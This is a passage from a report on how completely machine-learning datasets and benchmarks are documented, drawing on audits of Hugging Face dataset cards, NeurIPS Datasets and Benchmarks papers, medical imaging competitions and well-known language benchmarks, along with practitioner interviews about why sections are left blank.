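The original sources of the text can be lost in a similar way. Developers often combine datasets into collections, and other developers then combine the collections. Each team tends to cite the previous paper rather than the websites where the text first appeared. Volunteers for the Initiative had to go through about 500 papers by hand to recover these sources. The Initiative has since expanded its audit to 3,916 datasets of text, speech and video.

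An accurate record of a dataset's license does not show that the creators had the right to grant it. Wu and colleagues describe MineDojo, a dataset with material from YouTube, Reddit and a wiki about the game Minecraft. Each source has its own terms, but the creators released the combined material under new licenses. Another team could not identify the owners of the images it had gathered from Flickr and other websites, so it did not license its dataset. An auditor who counts licenses would credit only MineDojo, although the second team was arguably more careful.

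### Data generated by models

When a language model writes the instances, a reader also needs to know which model and version the creators used, what instructions they gave it, and how they checked the output. Knowing the model matters for benchmarks because a model may have an advantage on questions that an earlier version of it wrote. The datasheet's acquisition question distinguishes data that is directly observable, reported by people, or inferred from other data, and model-written text does not fit easily into any of these categories. The question mentions models only as a way to guess things like a person's age or language.

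Model-generated data was already common in 2023. Longpre and colleagues found that models had generated 45.5% of the datasets restricted to noncommercial or academic use, compared with 12.8% of those open to commercial use. One reason for the gap is that many creators had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibit using their output to develop competing models. The researchers counted these terms as a noncommercial license, although people dispute whether the terms bind someone who did not generate the data. A developer therefore needs to know which model produced a dataset to judge the legal risk of using it.

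There is little evidence on how well creators document their use of models. Wu and colleagues found 39 papers with synthesized data, a category that also includes existing datasets that creators had substantially transformed. They warn that the origin of such data becomes unclear if creators don't explain the transformation, and they found two papers that did not describe the sampling. Hutiri and colleagues found almost no ethical information for synthetic voice data beyond licensing, but synthetic voices were the main data in only about 2% of their datasets. Synthetic methods were far more common for annotations such as transcripts, at 28%, so a benchmark made entirely of recordings of real people can still have a model's mistakes in its answer key.

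A record of model use lets other people choose datasets by it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the Initiative's records to choose which task datasets to include. It kept only those with English text or code, an open license, recognized public-domain sources and no model-generated text. Where a dataset's creators had left the source and license blank, these filters could be applied only after someone else had traced them.

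## How complete dataset pages are on public repositories

Many people choose a dataset from its download page, without reading the paper that introduced it. Three teams of researchers measured how complete these pages are. In one audit, very few datasets scored above 50%; in another, 71.5% had no documentation; in the third, 86.0% of the most popular pages were complete. These results can all be true because the teams used different samples and different rules for what counts as complete. The audits cover datasets in general, not only benchmarks, and describe the sites as they were in early 2023 or before.

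### Popular datasets on four sites

Rondina and colleagues assessed their 100 download pages, 25 from each site, using a checklist of 39 fields based mainly on the datasheet's questions. They scored each field 1 if the information was there, 0 if it was missing, or "NA" if the field did not apply. A page's completeness is the average of its ones and zeros. For example, a page with 12 ones, 22 zeros and 5 NAs scores 12 out of 34, or 35%. Because NAs are excluded, a table of chemical measurements isn't marked down for leaving out consent.

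Very few of the 100 datasets scored above 50%. Hugging Face had the highest average and the UCI repository the lowest, but the sites did not differ much. The best page, Hugging Face's card for CNN/Daily Mail (a collection of more than 300,000 news articles), had thorough information in every section.

Uses and motivation were the most complete sections, while collection and processing were the least. Averaging the published rates for the fields in each section gives about 57% for uses, 50% for motivation, 17% for processing and 13% for collection. Rondina and colleagues conclude that creators document how to use a dataset much better than how they built it. In the uses section, however, only 2 of the 100 pages named a use to avoid. No page listed corrections or explained what happens to older versions.

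A section's score also depends on which fields the auditors put in it. Rondina and colleagues counted the license under uses, whereas the datasheet covers it under distribution. Without the license, the average for uses falls to about 52%, just above motivation. Composition averages about 28%, but its 14 fields include three kinds of statistical analysis that no datasheet question requires and that none of the pages had. Without those three, its average rises to about 36%. The low scores for collection and processing depend less on the choice of fields, because nearly all of their fields had low rates.

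Choosing popular datasets may have lowered the scores, since many came from a time when researchers cared less about documentation. Their creators could have improved the pages later, but none of the 50 datasets from OpenML and UCI had an update after the start of 2021.

### All the datasets on Hugging Face

The other two audits covered a single site but started from every dataset on it. For *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023), Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues collected the cards of all 6,758 datasets that were on Hugging Face on July 4, 2022. Of these, 1,925 (28.5%) had a card with anything in it. They describe the other 71.5% as having no card, but some of those datasets had an empty card.

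They then read a random sample of 321 of the non-empty cards, enough to estimate most percentages to within about five points. Two readers checked whether the text under each heading matched what Hugging Face's template specifies for it. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The middle column of the table gives their results for the template's five main sections. The last column shows each result multiplied by 28.5%, an estimate of the share of all datasets with content in that section.

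| Section of the template | Non-empty cards with content | All datasets with content (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset description | 68% | 19% |
| Dataset structure | 67% | 19% |
| Additional information | 46% | 13% |
| Dataset creation | 17% | 5% |
| Considerations for using the data | 9% | 3% |

In July 2022, about 1 in 20 dataset pages had anything in the dataset creation section, which covers why the creators made the dataset, where the data came from and who labeled it. Even fewer had anything in the considerations section, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations.

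Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) repeated the count in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, using data from March 16, 2023. Hugging Face then had 24,065 datasets, of which 14,011 (58.2%) had a card file. But 6,578 of those files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a non-empty card. That share had barely changed since July 2022, although the number of datasets had more than tripled.

Yang and colleagues used a program to search the 7,433 non-empty cards for the exact titles of the template's five main sections and check for content under each. A card counted as complete if all five sections had content. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% of the cards were complete, compared with 7.9% among datasets that nobody had downloaded.

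Five annotators rated a random sample of 150 non-empty cards on a scale up to 5. The average score was 2.92 for the dataset description, 1.21 for preprocessing, and 1.14 for guidance on using the data. The low preprocessing score is consistent with Rondina and colleagues' results, which came from a different checklist and sample.

Yang and colleagues report that the considerations section makes up 2.1% of the words in the 100 most downloaded cards. Their discussion mistakenly describes this as the share of cards that contain the section, but 86 of those 100 cards had content in all five sections, including considerations. In an appendix, they put the completion rate for considerations on Hugging Face at 8%, close to the 9% that Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found by hand.

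### Popularity and documentation

The gap between 86.0% and 7.9% is a correlation with several plausible explanations. A good card may attract users. A popular dataset has more users who might notice missing information and add it. Large organizations may be better at both publicizing and documenting their datasets.

Yang and colleagues tried to test whether documentation affects downloads. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, then deleted the section on how to use the data from cards that had one. Predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. The model had therefore learned to associate such sections with popularity, but this doesn't show that adding one would increase downloads, because the association may not be causal. An experiment would have to add the section to randomly chosen cards and compare their downloads with those of the other cards.

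Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also split their sample into more and less downloaded halves, and found no significant difference in how complete the cards were. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but the two studies compared very different groups. A random sample of 321 cards from 1,925 would include only about 17 of the 100 most downloaded, so the more downloaded half consisted mostly of fairly ordinary datasets. Good documentation may have been concentrated among the most downloaded datasets.

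People see the cards for famous datasets most often, so these cards may give anyone choosing a specialized benchmark too favorable an impression of the rest of the site.

### Why the results differ

Completeness figures differ most according to whether they count datasets or downloads. In March 2023, 30.9% of datasets on Hugging Face had a non-empty card, which is the better guide to what creators do. Datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% of all downloads, which is the better guide to what users encounter. This share is so high because people mostly download the same few datasets, with the top 82 accounting for 80% of downloads.

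Popularity cannot explain all of the disagreement. Rondina and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both sampled popular Hugging Face datasets, yet few of Rondina's scored above 50%, while most of Yang's top 100 counted as complete. This gap is probably mainly due to how the two studies measured completeness. Rondina and colleagues looked for dozens of specific pieces of information, while Yang and colleagues required only some text in each of five broad sections.

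Headings are a poor guide to content. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that every card in their sample had all five main sections, but only 9% had content in the considerations section.

The two Hugging Face audits also seem to disagree about how often subsections are filled in. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of the template's 17 subsections had completion rates above 50%, while Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found that 10 of 19 were empty on at least 57% of the cards. The template was essentially the same in both audits, and it has 19 subsections if those on source data and annotations count as two each.

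The likely explanation is that Yang and colleagues calculated each subsection's rate only among cards that included its parent section. Suppose 9 of 100 cards have a considerations section, and 6 of those 9 discuss bias. The completion rate for bias is then 67% among cards with the section but 6% among all cards. Someone who saw only the 67% figure might think most creators discuss bias.

### One card under three rules

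Suppose the creators of a benchmark of 2,000 chemistry questions upload this card to Hugging Face. Every other subsection has a heading but no text.

| Section | What the creators wrote |
|---|---|
| Dataset description | Summary: "2,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions for testing language models." Languages: "English." |
| Dataset structure | Data fields: "A question, four options and the correct letter." |
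| Dataset creation | Curation rationale: "The questions cover organic and inorganic chemistry." |
| Considerations for using the data | Other known limitations: "Some of the answers may be wrong." |
| Additional information | Licensing: "CC BY 4.0." |

Under Yang and colleagues' rule, the card is complete. All five titles are there, and each has some text under it.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues' readers would be stricter, because they compared the text with the heading. A curation rationale should explain why the creators made the dataset, but this one only lists what the questions cover, so the readers would find no suitable content in the dataset creation section. They would accept 5 of the 19 subsections, or 26%.

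Five fields in Rondina and colleagues' checklist apply only to data about people, so the other 34 would probably apply to these chemistry questions. The card covers six of them: the purpose, a description of the instances, their number, possible errors, a recommended use and the license. Hugging Face's page features would supply two more, information about updates and a way to contribute, because all 25 Hugging Face pages in the audit got credit for both. The total is 8 out of 34, or 24%. A lenient reader might find one or two more, such as by accepting the uploader's account name as the creator, but the card would still be far below 50%.

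| Rule | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: text in all five main sections | 5 of 5 | Complete |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues: suitable text in each subsection | 5 of 19 | 26%, with nothing suitable under dataset creation |
| Rondina and colleagues: specific information anywhere on the page | 8 of 34 | 24% |

If the creators had instead written three detailed pages under their own headings, such as "Who wrote the questions" and "Who paid for them", the card would have failed because Yang and colleagues' program would have found none of the five titles. Rondina and colleagues would still have given it credit for every answer.

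None of the three rules covers whether the answers are true. A reader looking for the source of the chemistry questions would learn nothing from the invented card, whatever its score. The stricter rules are more informative for this, but the score for the relevant question is more useful than any total.

### How placeholders get onto pages

Many stub entries on Hugging Face dataset pages are "[More Information Needed]" placeholders left over from the site's template. Uploading the template unchanged produces a page that looks organized but contains almost no information. One such page has the placeholder under headings from source data to citation and ends by thanking "@github-username", the template's stand-in for a contributor's name. Another page still has the title "Dataset Card for Dataset Name".

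Hugging Face told creators in an older version of its *Create a dataset card* guide that they could write the placeholder "[More Information Needed]" in any field they were unable to complete. The placeholder is therefore as ambiguous as a blank in a datasheet, because it may come from creators who looked for an answer or from creators who never read the question.

Software can produce dataset pages without anyone opening the template. LeRobot, an open-source library for recording robot movements and training robots on them, includes a function that creates a dataset card from a template file. The program can fill in whatever it recorded, but a person has to explain why the dataset was made.

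One dataset page made with the LeRobot library lists 50 recorded episodes and two camera views, called "laptop" and "phone". The episodes total 28,159 frames at 30 frames per second, or about 16 minutes of activity. The homepage, paper and citation fields all read "[More Information Needed]", and the robot type is "unknown". Nothing on the page explains what the robot was doing. Another page made with the library has only a few tags and a sentence crediting LeRobot.

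The type of robot is often missing. *LeRobot* (2026), the paper that presents the library, lists 2,370 datasets whose robot is "unknown", which together have been downloaded more than 700,000 times. This is a practical problem because movements recorded on one robot arm may not work on another with different joints.

Pages like these are hard to audit automatically. The page with 50 episodes has enough text to count as a non-empty card, but it would fail Yang and colleagues' test for complete cards because it has only two of the five main sections. An untouched copy of the older template has all five section titles with placeholder text under each, so a program would count it as complete unless it ignored placeholders.

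Yang and colleagues don't mention placeholders when describing their method, so some of the cards they counted as complete may have had sections containing only placeholders. The considerations section's small share of words is consistent with this, since one placeholder in each of its three subsections would total nine words, or about 2% of a 450-word card. Short but real answers would produce a similar share, so this is only suggestive. An auditor could check by deleting the placeholders and recounting the complete cards.

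### Growth since 2023

The three audits are now best read as a record of the past, because Hugging Face has grown quickly. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, counted 570,802 datasets on the site on December 1, 2025. It passed 1 million in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). The 24,065 datasets that Yang and colleagues studied would be about 2% of today's total, even if all of them were still there.

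Nobody appears to have published a count of empty or placeholder dataset cards for 2025 or 2026. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes its datasets as "accompanied by extensive documentation", without giving a completion rate. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), which presents an automatic card generator, reports that "numerous fields remain unfilled" in descriptions collected from the site in August 2025, but it does not give a number either.

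The closest recent figure comes from a study of licenses, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026). It found no README file, and therefore no dataset card, for 1,158 of 3,338 datasets (34.7%). In March 2023, the equivalent figure for the whole site was 41.8%.

This is weak evidence of improvement, because Jewitt and colleagues selected datasets that people were using. Each was listed as training data for a model used by at least one application on GitHub, or for an earlier model on which that one was based. If the pattern that Yang and colleagues found still holds, these datasets should be better documented than average, yet about a third had no card. Jewitt and colleagues did not measure how many of the existing cards contained only placeholders.

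Tags are also a poor measure of completeness. Wilson and colleagues found language and task tags for fewer datasets than details such as download counts, because creators mostly add these tags themselves, while the site records download counts automatically. A card without these tags can still describe its dataset well, and many datasets, such as image collections, have no language to report.

The largest recent count is of models rather than datasets. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) generated a standard inventory from the public page of each of 97,940 models on Hugging Face and scored how complete it was. The average was 54.3 out of 100 overall, but only 19.5% for the part that comes from the model's card. Datasets have different templates and creators, so their completeness could be higher or lower.

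Some information has probably become easier to find, because sites can now work out facts such as file formats and column names from the data itself. But Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) point out in *CroissantMiner* that sites can fill in only this kind of structural information automatically. Somebody still has to explain where the data came from and what its limits are. *CroissantMiner* also reports that people added more than 32,000 datasets a month to Hugging Face in 2025, which is more than the site's entire collection in March 2023.

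The mix of datasets on Hugging Face has also changed. AI World's *From the bottom to the top* (2025) reports that robotics datasets on the site rose from 1,145 in 2024 to 26,991 in 2025, making robotics the largest task category. Text generation was second, with about 5,000. Software may account for part of this lead, because pages made with LeRobot often carry a robotics tag, while the creators of most other datasets have to add a task tag themselves. A new audit would need to report software-generated cards separately from human-written ones. Otherwise, a change to LeRobot's template could raise or lower the completion rate for the whole site without any creator documenting a dataset differently.

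## How complete the documentation of peer-reviewed benchmarks is

Peer-reviewed benchmarks document basic points such as purpose more fully than the average download page does, as one would expect when a conference can reject a paper for an undocumented dataset. But reviewers have also accepted many papers with large gaps in their documentation. Most of the evidence comes from the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track, where the documentation rules have changed several times since 2021.

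### What NeurIPS has required

In the track's first call for papers, NeurIPS (2021) required submissions of new datasets to include documentation of the dataset and its intended uses, an explicit license, and a plan for hosting and maintenance. The organizers recommended four documentation formats, including the datasheet. NeurIPS (2022) repeated the rule.

NeurIPS (2023) added data cards to the recommended formats and told reviewers that documentation must come "via structured templates (e.g. TODO)". The organizers presumably meant to replace "TODO" with the name of a template, but it was still in the NeurIPS (2024) call. Hugging Face pages contain similar placeholders.

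The 2024 call also introduced Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets. One paragraph encouraged authors to use it, but another listed it as compulsory. The organizers later said they had encouraged its use. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) explain in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that many authors found Croissant burdensome in 2024, but that by 2025 the main hosting sites could generate the files automatically.

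Croissant became clearly compulsory in 2025. NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* (2025) allowed the organizers to reject a paper without review if its Croissant file was invalid. The NeurIPS (2025) call no longer recommended datasheets or the other formats by name.

In 2026 the track became the Evaluations and Datasets track, and the organizers extended the rule to require "responsible AI" fields in each Croissant file, on subjects such as limitations and biases (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

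| Year | Written documentation | Croissant file |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Compulsory, with datasheets as one of four recommended formats | Not mentioned |
| 2022 | Same as 2021 | Not mentioned |
| 2023 | Compulsory, with data cards as a fifth format | Not mentioned |
| 2024 | Same as 2023 | Encouraged in one place, compulsory in another |
| 2025 | No format recommended by name | Compulsory |
| 2026 | No format recommended by name | Compulsory, with responsible AI fields |

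NeurIPS has never required a datasheet specifically. A paper from 2021 to 2024 without one may still have followed the rules by documenting its dataset in another format.

The fields in the NeurIPS (2026) hosting guidelines only partly overlap with the datasheet's questions. They cover limitations, biases, sensitive information, use cases, social impact, synthetic data, source datasets, and how the creators collected, processed and labeled the data. In the use cases field, creators should state what real-world concept the data is meant to measure and give evidence that it does. The datasheet has no such question, and for a benchmark this is probably the most valuable field on the list. But the guidelines have no field for the funder, and the field descriptions don't mention pay or consent. Creators could therefore complete every field without naming a company that paid for the benchmark and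 owns its questions.

Creators who leave out these answers risk rejection, although the guidelines say of this information only that reviewers "will check for its presence". A reviewer who follows this literally could accept "Some of the answers may be wrong" as a statement of limitations. The timing may not have encouraged careful answers either. The post in which Vanschoren and colleagues advised authors to complete the fields as early as possible is dated May 4, 2026, two days before the paper deadline.

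In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) limits the Croissant requirement to papers that introduce new datasets, so the many benchmarks that reuse existing data may be exempt. The NeurIPS (2026) call is stricter about benchmarks that are collections of datasets, and makes authors responsible for checking that the underlying datasets comply, including those that already existed. Authors could reasonably be unsure which rule applies to them. They should describe any private test set in the paper, but only the public part of the benchmark has to meet the hosting rules.

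### How many papers came with a datasheet

Wu and colleagues reviewed 238 NeurIPS papers that presented datasets, including every such paper from 2021 and 2022 and a random sample from 2023. They recorded whether each paper came with a datasheet, and their review also covered provenance.

| Year | Papers read | With a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All 73 | 48% |
| 2022 | All 85 | 62% |
| 2023 | 80 of 193 | 53% |

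These figures are a lower bound. Wu and colleagues checked only each paper and the materials submitted with it, so they would have missed a datasheet that appeared only on the dataset's download page.

The share rose and then fell, so there is no clear trend. The 2023 figure comes from a sample and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 61%, so it may have been lower than in 2021 or well above it.

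Some accepted papers did not meet even the compulsory requirements. NeurIPS had required an explicit license from the beginning, but Wu and colleagues could not find one for 36 of the 238 papers (15%), even after checking the sites where the datasets were available. (A table in the same review gives 30.) At least one team had a good reason, since it could not identify who owned its images, but it is unlikely that all of them did.

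### How much the documentation covers

Bhardwaj and colleagues assessed the documentation's content as well as its format. They wrote a rubric with 18 elements, such as data collection, representativeness and ethics. For each element, a dataset passes or fails a minimum standard, and datasets that pass are then rated "full", "partial" or "none" against a higher "standard of excellence".

The researchers refined the rubric on 30 datasets and then applied it to 30 more, about ten per year from 2021 to 2023. Two reviewers scored each dataset. Their median agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is very high for judgments of this kind. The reviewers discussed their disagreements and could then change their scores, so two people working alone would probably agree less often.

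The best dataset passed 86% of the minimum criteria and the worst passed 39%. All 30 datasets met the minimum criteria for purpose, suitability (whether the data fits its purpose) and reliability (whether the documentation explains what the data represents). The pass rate was 93% each for collection, processing and annotation. These rates are much higher than those Rondina and colleagues found on download pages, where collection and processing were the least complete sections.

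The minimum standard is easy to meet, however. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of a dataset of images captured from videos of computer screens. Its creators could pass on reliability by describing the videos, but they would fall short of excellence if nobody else could watch them to check the description. More than half of the ratings were passes on 14 of the 18 elements, but more than half were "full" on only one.

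No dataset passed on "context awareness" or "environmental footprint". The first required a statement about how the creators' own backgrounds and assumptions might have shaped the dataset, and the second required a calculation of the environmental impact of making it. The 2021 datasheet has no question about either, so even a perfect datasheet would have failed on both. Without these two elements, the best dataset's score rises from 86% to about 97%. A low overall score on this rubric therefore partly reflects criteria that NeurIPS authors rarely think to address.

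### Did documentation get worse?

The scores in Bhardwaj and colleagues' sample fell from year to year.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of minimum criteria passed | 78% | 67% | 61% |
| Median share of "full" ratings for excellence | 29% | 25% | 13% |
| Datasets with structured documentation | 80% | Not given | 50% |

This apparent steady decline, during a period when NeurIPS was adding requirements, could be due to chance. With about ten datasets sampled a year, the fall in structured documentation from 80% to 50% is the difference between eight datasets and five. If the true rate had been the same in both years, random sampling would still produce a gap at least this large about a third of the time.

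The fall in the median pass rate, from 14 of the 18 elements to 11, is harder to dismiss. Judging roughly from how much the 30 datasets varied, each year's median has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. A drop of 17 points is more than chance would usually produce, but the real change could be anywhere from a few points to almost 30. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a slight downward trend and conclude only that they found no evidence of improvement.

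Wu and colleagues' larger review doesn't show a steady decline in the use of datasheets. The starting figures also differ. Bhardwaj and colleagues found structured documentation for 80% of datasets, while Wu and colleagues found datasheets for 48% of papers. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random sample of ten papers would rarely include eight with datasheets if only 48% of all papers had one. The figures probably differ because Bhardwaj and colleagues also counted other formats, such as data statements.

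The track grew from 174 accepted papers in 2021 to 322 in 2023, so the later samples may include more teams that were new to publishing datasets. If documentation did get worse, this could be one reason, but neither study tested it.

### Having a datasheet and answering its questions

Wu and colleagues recorded whether a datasheet existed, while Bhardwaj and colleagues scored all of the creators' documentation, wherever it appeared. Neither group scored the datasheets question by question, so their results don't show how many NeurIPS datasets have documentation that names a funder, gives the dates of collection or states what the labelers earned.

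A datasheet with "see paper" under most of the questions would count toward the 53% for 2023, but a thorough description of the data in a 30-page appendix would not if it didn't use a template.

Wu and colleagues' figures offer indirect evidence about the datasheets' answers. About 130 of the 238 papers had a datasheet, but only 96 had an "ethical disclosure", which the researchers defined as any reasoning about ethics, potential harms or broader impacts in the paper or its supplementary materials. At least 34 of the papers with a datasheet, or about a quarter, therefore had no ethical disclosure.

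Even a brief answer to the datasheet's questions about ethical review, offensive content or uses to avoid should have counted as a disclosure. Some of these datasets may not have involved people, in which case "not applicable" would be a proper answer. The researchers may also have missed a few answers in long datasheets. But a fair number of these datasheets probably had blank or very thin answers on ethics.

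A proper count would require someone to read each datasheet and judge each answer, which is slow. Even after practice, Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about an hour per dataset to assess their 18 elements. They suggest that NeurIPS appoint reviewers specifically for dataset documentation, at first only for papers that other reviewers have flagged. At an hour each, reviewing all 1,995 submissions in 2025 would have taken roughly 2,000 hours if every submission had a dataset.

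### What the 2025 rules changed

In a review of the 2025 track, NeurIPS reports that 11.9% of the compulsory Croissant files in the first round of submissions had no license, 4.9% had no description of the dataset and 3.5% had no web address. Fewer than 1% lacked the dataset's name.

The missing licenses are notable because authors only had to choose a license and enter it. The 11.9% is not far below the 15% of earlier papers for which Wu and colleagues found no license. However, those earlier papers had been accepted, while the 11.9% covers first submissions, whose authors still had time to correct the file. Reviewers could also notice the problem from the automated report on each file.

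The responsible AI fields better show what creators will write, because hosting sites don't fill them in. These fields were optional in 2025, and NeurIPS describes their use as "minimal", without giving a number. This is the clearest sign of how much NeurIPS authors will document voluntarily in this format, although many may have covered the same subjects in their papers. Results for 2026, when the fields became compulsory, would show how much the requirement changed their use.

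Few people may have compared the documentation with the data. In a survey after the 2025 reviews, 11% of the reviewers who responded had relied on the papers alone, without looking at the datasets directly. Only 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers responded, and they were probably more conscientious than average, so the true share could be higher.

### Medical imaging competitions

Careful documentation is especially important for medical benchmarks because doctors may eventually use the programs that do well on them. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2025) examined 249 competitions held from 2018 to 2023. In these competitions, teams submit programs for tasks such as outlining a tumor in a brain scan, and the organizers rank the programs on the same test data. Researchers often keep using the data as a benchmark for years.

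Thirty observers recorded what organizers had reported about each of the 458 tasks in the 249 competitions, using competition websites, papers and the design documents that organizers register in advance. A third of the competitions had no associated publication, so the results cover some benchmarks that never had a peer-reviewed paper.

| Information | Tasks where it was missing |
|---|---|
| How much the annotators disagreed | 74% |
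| Criteria for which patients were eligible | 50% |
| How the organizers selected cases | 49% |
| Scanner or other device | 43% |
| Description of the patients studied | 41% |
| How the organizers removed identifying details | 40% |
| Ethics approval (where applicable) | 35% |

Some of these gaps make the rankings hard to interpret. To score a program that outlines tumors, the organizers compare its outlines with ones drawn by people, typically two per case. If two experts often disagree about where a tumor ends, a small lead over another program may mean only that the winner's outlines happened to resemble one expert's style. For 74% of tasks, readers can't tell how large this disagreement was.

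The organizers had fully documented the instructions for annotators in 40% of tasks. The other 60% includes tasks with partial documentation. The 40% figure is far below the 93% of NeurIPS datasets that passed on annotation, partly because Reinke and colleagues looked for enough detail, whereas a NeurIPS dataset only had to meet a minimum standard.

The organizers sufficiently described how they divided the data into training and test sets for only 19% of tasks. Without that description, a reader can't rule out that both sets contain scans of the same patient. The organizers gave the balance of men and women for 30% of tasks and a sufficiently detailed breakdown of ages for 5%. A hospital that mainly treats people over 80 would seldom be able to find out whether the test included any patients that old.

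The percentages are shares of tasks, and some competitions had as many as ten tasks, so one poorly documented competition could count several times. This could shift individual figures by a few points, but it is unlikely to explain gaps this wide.

Conference chairs approve the design of many competitions in advance, including the license for the data. Reinke and colleagues also found that only 40% of the peer-reviewed competitions ended up using the approved license. A check at the time of review would miss this problem, and someone who relied on the approved design document would often have the wrong terms.

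### Well-known language benchmarks

Benchmarks that AI companies regularly cite have the same kinds of gaps as the medical competitions. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) audited the documentation of 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and five large collections of captioned images, which are mainly training data. Not all 16 went through peer review. The audit cites GSM8K, for example, as a preprint.

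Two annotators read the papers, dataset cards and code repositories for each resource. They scored each subject 0 if it was absent, 1 if the documentation mentioned it, and 2 if the documentation provided something users could inspect and apply, such as a data field or a scoring rule. The annotators disagreed on one of 96 scores.

| Subject | Mentioned (1 or 2) | Open to inspection (2) |
|---|---|---|
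| Where the content came from | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Intended users or settings | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| How scoring treats equivalent answers | 12 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| Who the annotators were | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Source links, or language or country tags | 6 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Spelling, date and unit conventions | 4 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The perfect result for sources is weak evidence of thorough documentation, because creators could earn the top score by naming a source such as Wikipedia, Reddit or a set of exams, without explaining what they had filtered out or when they collected the data. Only five of the 16 resources provided links or tags to help readers trace individual items.

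The zero for intended users may be too harsh. All 16 sets of documentation mentioned the people or settings that the results were meant for. It is unclear what a data field or rule for this would look like, so the zero may partly reflect a criterion that few creators could meet. The more practical concern is that creators rarely connect the source of their data to the intended users. For example, Nayeem and Rafiei describe a medical benchmark built from professional exam questions. Its documentation may explain where the questions came from without showing whether a high score means anything for doctors in different health systems.

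Missing information about annotators is the most worrying gap for a benchmark, because annotators often decide which answers count as correct. The documentation for seven of the 16 resources contained nothing about who the annotators were, how the creators recruited them or how anyone checked their work. A statement that there were no human annotators would have been enough for a score of 1. MMLU, one of the most widely cited tests of language models, scored 0 for annotator information and 5 out of 12 overall.

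Scoring was better documented, with 11 resources earning the top score, even though the datasheet has no question about it. But a well-documented scoring rule can still be a poor one. DROP, a reading benchmark, earned the top score, and its official scoring program is public. Nayeem and Rafiei took correct answers and changed only the spelling or the format of a date or time, such as writing "19:00" for "7 pm". DROP's exact-match rule counted 33.3% of the rewritten answers as correct.

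The test used a small set of answers chosen because they could be rewritten in this way, and the margin of error is wide, so the result doesn't mean that DROP marks two-thirds of all correct answers wrong. But a model that writes dates in the British style could lose points, and its developer could find out why only because DROP's creators had published the rule.

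## Why sections are left empty, and whether readers use them

The auditors counted missing answers but did not ask creators why they left them out. Most evidence about the reasons comes from interviews, often with people who document datasets for use inside a company. Few of the interviewees were making benchmarks, so their reasons may not fully explain the missing answers on public pages and in papers.

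### What happened when practitioners filled in a datasheet

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at one large technology company to answer the datasheet's questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. The study does not name the company, but four of the five researchers worked at Microsoft. Two of them had helped design the datasheet, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its problems.

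The participants came from four teams and included software engineers, data scientists and machine-learning scientists. In summer 2020, the researchers interviewed each of them for about 50 minutes, then emailed them a 15-page form with 51 questions and a well-written example. They interviewed everyone again about two weeks later. Participants completed 12 datasheets, two of which covered the same dataset in nearly identical words, so the researchers analyzed 11.

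Only one of the 11 participants gave consistently detailed answers. Most answered the first part of a question and ignored the follow-ups. When they did not know an answer, they often left a blank or wrote that they were unsure. Only one asked a colleague for help, and that was to confirm an answer.

Participants saw documentation mainly as a practical aid that could preserve knowledge when someone left the team, help people find datasets, and save its writer from answering the same questions repeatedly. They most wanted to know whether company policy allowed them to use a dataset. They rarely connected the questions with possible harm until the interviewers prompted them, although Gebru and colleagues had written several of the questions to make people consider it.

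Participants found questions about future uses hard. One objected that they "cannot predict the future", and five answered the question about tasks to avoid with some version of "no". Others were unsure what counted as their dataset, because they had combined several sources or because new data kept arriving. Ten of the 14 had chosen a constantly growing dataset, although the researchers wanted static ones. Such datasets don't even have a fixed number of instances.

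Participants asked for a form that would hide irrelevant questions and offer menus of answers. They also wanted it to be searchable, built into the tools they already used, and automated wherever possible.

The exercise was artificial because participants received every question at once, for a dataset that already existed. Some probably made less effort than they would have for a real release. Heger and colleagues therefore warn against reading the study as an evaluation of datasheets. All but two participants chose data that would stay inside the company. Those two were the closest to benchmark creators, since they were building a dataset for other people to develop or test models with.

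### Time and weak incentives

In Heger and colleagues' study, one participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, concluded from 22 empirical studies, including that one, that organizations rarely prioritize documentation unless a regulation or a client demands it, and that staff often expect it to count for little when they seek promotion. The people who write documentation often don't benefit from it. Under time pressure, some copy text from the documentation of a different system.

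*Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts the datasheet for health datasets, reports that interviewees who work with health data weighed the time and effort of documentation against its impact, and that many thought good incentives were lacking. One said that people spend a great deal of time documenting a new open-source tool because that is accepted practice at launch. This suggests that people can find the time when their field expects documentation.

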